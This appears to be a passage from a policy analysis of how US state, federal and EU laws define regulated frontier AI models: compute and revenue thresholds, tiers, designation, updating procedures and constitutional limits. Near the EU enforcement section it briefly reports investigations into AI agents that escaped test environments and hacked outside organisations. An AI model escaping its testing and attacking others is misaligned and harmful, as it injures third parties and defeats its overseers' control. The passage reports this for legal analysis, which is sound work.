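California's next attempt, SB 53, sorts frontier developers by size instead of setting a cost condition. Every frontier developer has some duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model, but only a "large" one, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 315 matches this, according to Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

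New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million. In March 2026 the state adopted California's wording instead, removing both the cost floor and the distillation clause. Removing the floor widened the class, because a model no longer had to meet a cost test as well as the compute test, while removing the distillation clause narrowed it.

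The distillation clause was the more valuable of the two. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so New York could have regulated a distilled model trained with about a fourteenth of the compute it now requires. But the clause would have been hard to enforce, because a developer may not know how much of its training text came from another company's model, and a regulator would have even more trouble proving it. The clause also didn't specify how much of a model's training had to rely on another model's outputs before it counted as distilled.

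Any cost condition needs its own accounting rules. SB 1047 used average cloud prices, so a company with cheap electricity or its own chips could not claim an unusually low cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can game a count that covers only end-to-end training and ignores abandoned branches of work. The paper would also include the cost of the larger "teacher" model used in distillation, but leave out resources that are open to everyone. A company that distils its own secret model would therefore have to count that model's cost, while a company that starts from a model anybody can download would not.

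A company with $400 million in revenue can build the same model as one with $600 million, so revenue doesn't measure danger. The better argument for a revenue condition is that a wrongful catch does more harm when the developer is small, because an audit that is a minor expense for a large company could take up much of a start-up's budget. In the earlier arithmetic, *k* is therefore lower for small firms, and the law can tolerate more misses among them. This justifies exempting a small firm from an expensive audit but not from reporting the theft of its model, because a report is cheap and the stolen model is just as dangerous.

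### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill tries to measure a developer's size better. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as California does. The two representatives had replaced that revenue test by the time they introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

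The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a foundation model by the same three features as California's SB 53. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill sorts developers into three tiers. For the larger two, it measures developers over the preceding 36 months and includes their affiliates. The duties below follow the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

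| Tier | Conditions | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a risk framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

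Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that tying coverage to investment would spare smaller innovators from red tape, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The change also brings some developers into coverage. Suppose three companies have each trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Company | "Large" in the June draft | "Large" in the FRONTIER Act |
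|---|---|---|
| AI start-up: $100 million revenue a year, $2 billion AI spending in three years | No | Yes |
| Car maker: $20 billion revenue a year, $600 million AI spending in three years | Yes | No |
| Research company: no revenue, $5 billion AI spending in three years | No | No |

The first two results are improvements, since AI spending is a better guide to a company's models than car sales are. The third is a mistake caused by joining the conditions with "and", because a company can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without a product. Such a lab would have only the lightest duties, however much it spent. The revenue condition may be meant to protect universities and charities, but exempting them by name would be safer.

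The definition of spending includes what a developer spends on security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion moves towards the heavier tier by testing its models more. The European Commission avoids this problem by leaving safety testing out of its compute count.

The bill has no equivalent of California's "intends to use", so a developer has to work out when it has "initiated the training" of a model that will pass 10²⁶ only months later. A court would probably look at the planned size of the run, so intention would still matter even though the bill doesn't mention it. The bill also defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled in that way. Read literally, this excludes the most obvious affiliate, a parent that owns the developer directly.

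Under the bill, an under secretary of commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The under secretary must take algorithmic efficiency into account, but efficiency gains mainly cause dangerous models to fall below the compute threshold, and raising the threshold would exclude more of them.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power applies regardless of the developer's revenue, which is sensible for an emergency. But it covers only models that meet the definition of a frontier model, so the secretary could not use it against an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

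The bill has not advanced far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and a second referral to the Science Committee. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

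One of the planned changes affects how much damage a bad federal definition could do. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, so states could not use new laws there to cover a model that the federal definition missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective. A model would then have duties if it met either the federal or a state definition, as if the definitions were joined by "or". Developers would have more definitions to check, but a federal mistake would do less damage. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so the tiers could also change.

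### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The FRONTIER Act still starts from a model, since it doesn't cover a company that spends $20 billion on AI until that company begins a run above 10²⁶. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Such a law would certainly cover OpenAI.

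This approach has good practical arguments for it. A rule about companies uses accounts that auditors already check, so it avoids the counting problems that a rule about models would have to settle, such as what counts as one model and whether failed attempts in reinforcement learning count. A company's total spending on AI also includes the reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments that a narrow compute count leaves out, and it doesn't fall when researchers find a more efficient method.

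Many of the duties, such as protecting against theft, supervising models used internally and reporting incidents promptly, depend on how the company runs itself. A company can't sensibly have good security for one model and poor security for another on the same servers. It would also know that the law applies to it long before it plans a particular training run.

The approach is less precise. If the definition ignored models altogether, the law would cover a large company's weather model but not a start-up's hacking model. The drafter could limit the first error by attaching the heavier duties only to activities that pose a serious risk, but would then have to identify those activities and face some of the model-based questions again.

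The second error, missing a small firm with a capable model, is harder to fix. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could once concentrate on large companies because capability came from ever larger pre-training runs, which only large companies could pay for and governments could identify by tracking spending. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending. DeepSeek is the usual example, because it estimated the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at only $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek would exceed a limit on total spending over three years. Small firms are therefore a stronger objection to a test based on revenue or on the cost of one run than to a test based on all AI spending.

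Even a spending test, like a compute threshold, is better at catching the first developer to reach a dangerous ability than at catching those who copy it later.

If a size threshold ignores affiliates, a large company could avoid it by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue. Counting affiliates prevents this, but it also gives a small laboratory the size of its parent, even if the parent has nothing to do with AI. Most affiliate rules depend on control, so they would leave out an investor that supplies most of a start-up's money and chips but doesn't control it. A drafter who wanted to include such an investor could base the test on who paid for the training run instead of who owns the developer.

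Open release is the most serious difficulty. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, so a duty on that company covers most of the risk. Once the company publishes the parameters, it loses that control, and most of the people who then modify the model will fall below any revenue or spending threshold. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that a rich laboratory can meet strict requirements more easily than a small open-source team.

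A developer-based law can still require a large company to assess a model before publishing it, which is the last point at which the assessment can prevent harm. But it doesn't cover a small company that publishes an equally dangerous model. A drafter who chooses this approach should therefore include a second condition, joined by "or", that covers individual models that prove dangerous, whoever made them. Developer size is still a reasonable way to decide who must carry out an expensive audit every year.

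### Eight models and five definitions

Before adopting a definition, a drafter should apply it to existing models. The eight below were chosen to differ in size, openness and purpose. The revenue column gives 2025 figures because California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so this is the test as a regulator would have applied it at the end of 2026.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Developer's 2025 revenue |
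|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI estimate | Over $10 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's figures | About $200 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁴, plus some reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's figures for V3 | Not published |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, February 2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | The institute's figures | Non-profit |
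| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate | Probably below $500 million alone; billions with affiliates |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026) | Not published | None | Over $10 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Not published | None | Over $10 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, October 2026) | Almost certainly below 10²⁶ | 49 billion active parameters | Below $500 million |

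DeepSeek-R1 was the leading Chinese open-weight model when it came out. Evo 2 is a biological model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Press reports put xAI's own revenue at $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, but xAI had merged with the social network X that spring and became part of SpaceX in 2026. Mistral's annualised revenue had reached only about $400 million by early 2026.

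Two of the definitions need interpretation. For "10²⁶ or equivalent capability", the test is whether a model matches Grok 3, the first known model above 10²⁶, on common general benchmarks. For the cyber benchmark, the table uses the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, Zero Energy, and counts a model as covered if it breaks in on at least half its attempts. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 would be the obvious choice, but officials have classified both the test and the pass mark, so that column would be blank for every recent model. The table marks a model "covered" or "not covered" only where public evidence leaves little doubt.

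| Model | 10²⁶ alone | 10²⁶ and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ presumption | 10²⁶ or equal capability | Cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown | Not covered |
| Evo 2 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
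| Grok 4 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Unknown | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A model can sometimes be classified even when a condition is marked unknown. If the conditions are joined by "and", failing one is enough to exclude a model, so Mistral's revenue is irrelevant once its compute is below 10²⁶. A model needs to meet only one condition under "or", which is why GPT-6 Astra is covered in the fourth column although OpenAI hasn't published its compute. A regulator with poor information should prefer "or" because it then needs to prove only the easiest condition.

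Whether DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 have "equal capability" depends on the subject and the settings, and the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did not specify either. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics exam on which xAI reported 52.2% for Grok 3 without extended reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, compared with 75.4% for Grok 3 without extended reasoning and 84.6% with it.

Adding the revenue condition changes nothing in this table. Grok 4 is the only model it could have removed, but Grok 4 stays in because the rule counts affiliates' revenue. At today's prices, hardly anyone without large revenues or a rich parent company can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The condition will begin to matter when such runs get cheap, so a drafter should also test it on a hypothetical company in 2030 with 30 employees and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

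To count errors, the drafter has to say what the law is for. Suppose its purpose is to control models that can break into a well-defended network. On the evidence of Zero Energy, Astra belongs in the class and the other models don't, leaving aside Mistral Large 4. The 10²⁵ presumption catches Astra but also wrongly catches GPT-4, Llama, Grok 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The capability clause catches Astra but also wrongly catches Grok 4, Sol and possibly R1. The cyber benchmark makes no errors, but only because the same test defines both the class and the danger. If the law is also meant to protect badly defended networks, Sol may belong in the class, and the benchmark misses it.

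The public can't fully count the errors under the 10²⁶ threshold alone, because nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether the two most important models, Sol and Astra, exceed it. Grok 4 is a wrongful catch. Suppose a regulator is confident that Sol is above 10²⁶ but sees a 10% chance that Astra is below it. The 10²⁶ threshold then gives two wrongful catches and a 10% chance of a serious miss, compared with four wrongful catches for the 10²⁵ presumption. The lower threshold does less harm if a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a wrongful catch. That could easily be true if the law only requires a short report, but it is much less certain if the law requires a licence. The regulator could also settle the question by demanding the compute figure from OpenAI, which would do much less harm than either error.

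Whether a definition covers the right models depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to monitor unfamiliar models should have covered GPT-4 in 2023, when it was probably the largest model anyone had trained, but only the 10²⁵ presumption includes it. For a law meant to prevent biological weapons, the relevant model is Evo 2, which all five definitions exclude.

It isn't clear that leaving out Evo 2 is an error. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, which made the model poor at working with those viruses. But they also published the parameters, so somebody else could later train it on the missing data. A drafter who wanted to include such models would need a separate "or" clause, because no adjustment to the general conditions would cover a model that can't answer a question in English. The biological threshold of 10²³ in Executive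 Order 14110 would have covered Evo 2, which exceeds it more than twentyfold, but also many academic models that pose no obvious danger. A clause using that threshold should therefore impose only a light duty unless it also considers which organisms the data describe.

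## Deciding borderline cases and updating the line

After a definition becomes law, it may misclassify a single model, such as a large one that turned out mediocre, or it may come to misclassify most models as the technology changes. Someone needs the power to correct each kind of mistake, though the same body need not correct both. The EU's AI Act has a detailed procedure for single models, but the American state laws have none.

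### The developer's argument

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* (text current to July 2026) requires the developer of a model with such capabilities to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model qualifies.

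Read literally, that includes a developer that matched the leaders with only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines are narrower. Until the Commission adds other criteria, a developer has to notify it only if the developer passes the compute threshold or heavily modifies a model already in the class. The Commission will therefore learn of a very capable small model only if somebody else notices it.

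A developer above the threshold can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. Usually it would argue that the model is less capable than the leading models. It should support this with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, with forecasts. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, a phrase that also appears in the Digital Markets Act. The argument is harder to make the further the model is above 10²⁵.

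A developer can't take a leading model out of the class by training it to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission treats such safeguards as part of complying with the duties. That seems right, because if safeguards could take a model out of the class, its developer would no longer have a duty under the Act to maintain them.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and forecasts a score of 60 on tests where the leading models score 85 to 90. It notifies the Commission by 15 March and encloses the forecast to argue that the extra duties shouldn't apply. Once the model passes the threshold, the company must comply with those duties even if the Commission hasn't answered, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission has to send a draft decision and let the company see the file and respond. If it accepts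 the argument on 1 July, the duties end that day. But if further training in the autumn raises the score to 84, the company has to notify the Commission again.

The procedure provides no express way to remove a model that entered the class through its compute but has since fallen behind. The Commission expects the level of "high-impact" capability to rise, so a model that led the field in 2024 may be far behind by 2027. But a developer can present its argument only with the notification, and Article 52 offers later reassessment only for models that the Commission designated individually.

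Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest exemptions that could fill this gap. They work at the Institute for Law & AI but were giving their own views. They would exempt a model from some requirements if it had fallen out of use, or if months of deployment had not materially added to a particular risk. Disuse justifies ending yearly paperwork, but not ending a dangerous model's protection against theft, since a thief could put it back into use.

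### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also add a model to the class on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the panel as having 60 independent experts.

If a model is below the compute threshold but the Commission finds it equivalent to the leading models under Annex XIII, the duties start when the Commission informs the developer. If the developer was required to notify the Commission and didn't, the duties apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can also fine the developer. A developer that honestly stayed below the threshold therefore faces no penalty for what it did before the designation.

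A developer can ask for reassessment of an Annex XIII designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that arose after the decision. A developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start must instead challenge the designation in the EU's courts, normally within two months.

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, leaving out trade secrets. The list should help a company that plans to modify somebody else's model, because its own duties depend partly on whether the original is in the class.

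### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since 2 August, the Commission's powers have included restricting a model's access to the market and imposing fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, five days earlier than the Mondaq account. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, so the Commission must already have had a working view of who belonged in the class. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but did not name them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

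No designation was publicly known by early December. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish developers' arguments, so the Commission may have accepted or rejected one without outsiders knowing.

The most awkward question of scope so far is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, which does not depend on their size. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the answer is unclear, and that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, which could describe a model under test. However, the guidelines say that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, and Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the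 rules cover the whole cycle. That answer works fairly well for a model the company later sells, but it is much weaker for one the company never releases.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. He also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Without that ability, the power to designate models won't correct many misses, because officials can't designate a model they don't know about.

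### A line without appeal

California, New York and Illinois set their line at 10²⁶ operations and provide no way to contest a particular model's classification. A developer can't have a weak model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ exempted, and the state can't add a dangerous one at 9 × 10²⁵ to the regulated class.

The earlier example of 100 models shows roughly how deciding borderline cases changes the number of errors. Ten of the models were dangerous, and the original line wrongly caught 12 harmless models and missed 2 dangerous ones. Suppose the law adds a right of rebuttal, which frees 6 of the 12 harmless models but also 1 dangerous one whose developer argues well. That leaves 6 wrongful catches and 3 misses, which is an improvement only if a miss is less than 6 times as bad as a wrongful catch. Suppose the regulator can also designate models, and it finds 1 of the missed models but wrongly adds 1 harmless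 one. There are then 7 wrongful catches and 2 misses. This is better than the original line however bad a miss is, because there are 5 fewer wrongful catches and the same number of misses.

Whether the improvement is worth paying for depends on the duty. At the costs used earlier, five unnecessary reports would cost $250,000, which may be less than the cost of the officials and lawyers, while five unnecessary licences would cost $100 million. A line without appeal is therefore easier to defend in a law like California's, where most of the duties are to publish and report, than in a licensing law. Such a line also lets a developer work out its status from its own logs and prevents officials from favouring particular companies.

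A drafter can give the regulator a designation power but make it hard to use. Arnold and Bernardo suggest this for open-source models. The law might generally exempt these models but allow a restriction if the regulator shows that the models materially increase a specific risk, that lighter measures would not be enough, and that the restriction is narrow. The regulator would need to show this before the developer publishes the parameters.

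### Who can change the number

Correcting single models won't save a threshold that has gone out of date. Four procedures are in use or on offer for changing it.

| Procedure | Who decides | Can the measure change too? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | The legislature | Yes | Often a year or more, if it passes |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | It can add benchmarks and indicators | Usually three to six months after adoption, plus drafting |
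| US federal rulemaking | An agency | Only if the statute allows it | Several months to several years |
| California's yearly review | Nobody; a department recommends | Only by a new statute | The review, then a new statute |

A statute has more democratic authority than a regulation and gives opponents fewer grounds to challenge it in court, but many people can block its passage. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore identifies an advantage in using both, with a general definition in the statute and a more detailed one that an agency keeps up to date.

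**Delegated acts.** The AI Act follows that plan. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise them if the legislature wants the class to stay small.

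The European Commission seems to want a small class. It explains in a question-and-answer document that after an update the threshold would still single out the most advanced models, and that the update could change the number or add thresholds. Raising the number alone would remove older models from the class that are still dangerous, but a second threshold based on capability could keep them in.

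The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on which models belong in which category. The guidelines that drew on their advice acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. They keep it as the most suitable test for now, at least for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and leave open the use of benchmarks later.

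EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law. A developer's claim that the scope of the duties is essential would probably fail, because the legislature expressly named these thresholds.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before training. But it can't change the threshold itself. Since most Californian statutes take effect on the January after they pass, even an uncontested recommendation would normally wait until 2028. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen by two-thirds in the meantime.

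Arnold and Bernardo had warned against this before SB 53 passed. They call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and expect a law without it to stop covering the right systems by default. (They say the final SB 1047 had no updating mechanism beyond an inflation adjustment, but the bill's text let an agency reset the compute threshold from 2027.) They name three worries that stop legislators from allowing updates: sudden changes that upset companies' plans, agencies that stretch the law too far, and agencies that lack the expertise. They propose reviews on a fixed timetable, limits on what an update may do, and a competent body with enough staff.

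**Federal rulemaking.** A US federal agency normally has to go through these steps to change a regulation:

1. It drafts the change. If the economic effects are large enough, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it, which typically adds several months.
2. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register and gives the public time to comment.
3. It answers the comments and publishes a final rule.
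4. It waits another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.

The Commerce Department took about eleven months to propose its reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 and had not finalized it four months later, when the next president revoked the order.

An agency can skip the waiting period, or the whole comment process, for "good cause" if following the usual steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security skipped the 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute or set a deadline for the final rule. Skipping the comment process denies outsiders the chance to point out mistakes, which an agency working on AI is likely to make.

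An agency that can't avoid the delay should allow for it when setting the threshold. If the rule will take 18 months and efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability will fall to about a fifth of its current level before the rule applies.

### Small electric motors

Updating the definition quickly is no use if a court then strikes it down. For forty years, American federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and give weight to the agency's view only as far as it persuades them.

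*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute about motors. An energy conservation statute regulates the "small electric motor" but does not define it precisely enough to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small. In 2011 the court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

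Today the court would first ask whether Congress had given the department the job of defining the term. The statute requires the department to set efficiency standards and testing requirements for these motors, but it doesn't explicitly mention defining them. The department could argue that the job of setting standards and testing requirements implies the job of defining the motors. If the judges disagreed with the department, they would compare the two definitions and choose the one closer to the statute.

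The same could happen to a compute threshold. Suppose Congress copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. An agency announces that 2 × 10²⁵ operations are now enough to reach that performance, and a developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ sues, claiming the right figure is 5 × 10²⁵. Unless the statute authorized the agency to set the figure, a judge might have to choose between two estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

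Congress can avoid this problem by adding a few words to the statute. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for its reporting duty. According to the paper, a statute with similar wording would probably be unaffected by *Loper Bright*. Justice Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would now take charge of questions such as which rules constrain AI, but the paper describes this warning as somewhat overstated for the same reason.

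The wording also has to be broad enough. Permission to update a compute figure may not include permission to replace it with a capability test, which an agency may need if somebody finds a way to train powerful models with little compute. But very broad permission can conflict with two other doctrines.

The **nondelegation doctrine** forbids Congress from giving its lawmaking power to an agency. In practice, Congress only has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would have to make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in details. The Court kept the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), but it still expects more guidance from Congress when the agency's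 power is greater. Congress can leave a minor technical term entirely to an agency, but "frontier model" would not be minor in a licensing law.

Under the **major questions doctrine**, an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it that authority. The doctrine affects how courts read a statute, but does not make the statute invalid. The Supreme Court first named it in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), when it rejected a rule on power plants' carbon emissions. The paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set "technical conditions". The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of system that needs little compute. A sceptical court might say that Congress never clearly approved the larger scheme.

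A well-drafted statute would name the agency and let it raise, lower or replace the threshold. It would list the kinds of measure the agency may use, such as compute, test results and spending, and state the purpose of the regulated class. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause to prevent overreach. Under one of their examples, the regulator would exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk to public health and safety. The clause should also help the statute survive a nondelegation challenge, because it gives the agency the guidance that the doctrine requires.

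In a proposal published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop a "dynamic" definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That body doesn't normally make binding rules, so Congress would have to specify whether its definition is binding. Maldonado also wants the class to stay relatively small, which will conflict with a definition based on danger once many models have dangerous capabilities.

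(These three doctrines concern federal agencies. State agencies answer to their own states' versions.)

### Thresholds that update themselves

A drafter who distrusts both agencies and future legislatures can write future changes to the threshold into the law. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the threshold is 10²⁶ and the largest known run is 10²⁷. Suppose also that efficiency triples each year and that the largest run grows fourfold each year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave in 2024.

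| Rule | Threshold at end of 2026 | At end of 2029 | Error it mainly corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | None |
| Indexed to efficiency | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Misses |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | Wrongful catches, if the aim is to monitor unfamiliar models |
| Sunset after three years | 10²⁶ | None, unless renewed | Wrongful catches under an outdated rule |

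The second and third rules start together and are about 1,700 times apart after three years, so no compromise between them makes much sense.

**Indexing to efficiency** divides the threshold each year by the estimated efficiency gain, so the class keeps covering models of roughly the same capability. If the statute fixes the rate in advance, a developer can look up the 2029 threshold today. But estimates of the rate vary widely, and errors compound. If the law assumes a sixfold yearly gain and the true gain is threefold, the threshold will be eight times too low after three years. An agency could instead publish a new rate each year, which would be more accurate, but developers wouldn't know the next year's threshold in advance. Either way, the threshold keeps falling, so a drafter who wants to keep universities out of the class should set a minimum threshold.

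**A threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest training run** keeps the class from growing much. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that about 14 to 16 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. Like a relative capability threshold, this rule is poor at controlling dangerous abilities, because a model trained with as much compute as today's largest run would drop out of the class after about 20 months if the largest run grew fourfold a year.

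A developer's duties again depend on its competitors, and here the size of their runs may be secret. The regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce one threshold each January for the year. Because the threshold would be a tenth of the largest run, anyone could work out that run's size, so the regulator would need to round the threshold quite coarsely.

**A sunset clause** ends the threshold, or the whole law, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The threshold is fully predictable until that date but unpredictable afterwards. A sunset clause would have helped with the American supercomputer controls, where Congress kept a discredited metric in force for years. However, if the legislature is deadlocked when the date arrives, the law will no longer cover any dangerous models.

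The drafter can reduce that risk by specifying what happens if nobody acts. Under the final SB 1047, the old definition would have stayed in force after 2026 until the agency adopted a new one. A law could instead halve the threshold on a set date unless the legislature chose another number. Developers would then have a reason to want a decision, whereas under an ordinary sunset, opponents of the law only have to delay the decision.

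## Checking the definition against free speech and vagueness law

A court can strike down the definition even when an agency clearly has the power to define the class, because the US Constitution also limits what Congress and the states may enact. A developer might argue that the law restricts its speech, that nobody can tell what the law covers, or that it burdens some companies and spares others for no good reason. Judges tolerate a very rough definition in an ordinary business regulation, but they may make the government justify its choices in detail when a law restricts speech.

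### Content-based and neutral rules

"Content-neutral" has its narrower meaning here because free speech law applies only to restrictions on speech. A restriction that applies because of a topic or message is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral restriction faces intermediate scrutiny, so the government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Both tests limit over-inclusion, but intermediate scrutiny gives a drafter much more room.

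In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a rule that depends on a sign's topic is content-based, whatever the motive. An Arizona town allowed large political signs around elections, but it limited signs giving directions to an event to six square feet and allowed them only from 12 hours before the event until an hour after it. A small church broke these limits while advertising its Sunday services. The Court found the limits content-based even though the town had nothing against the church.

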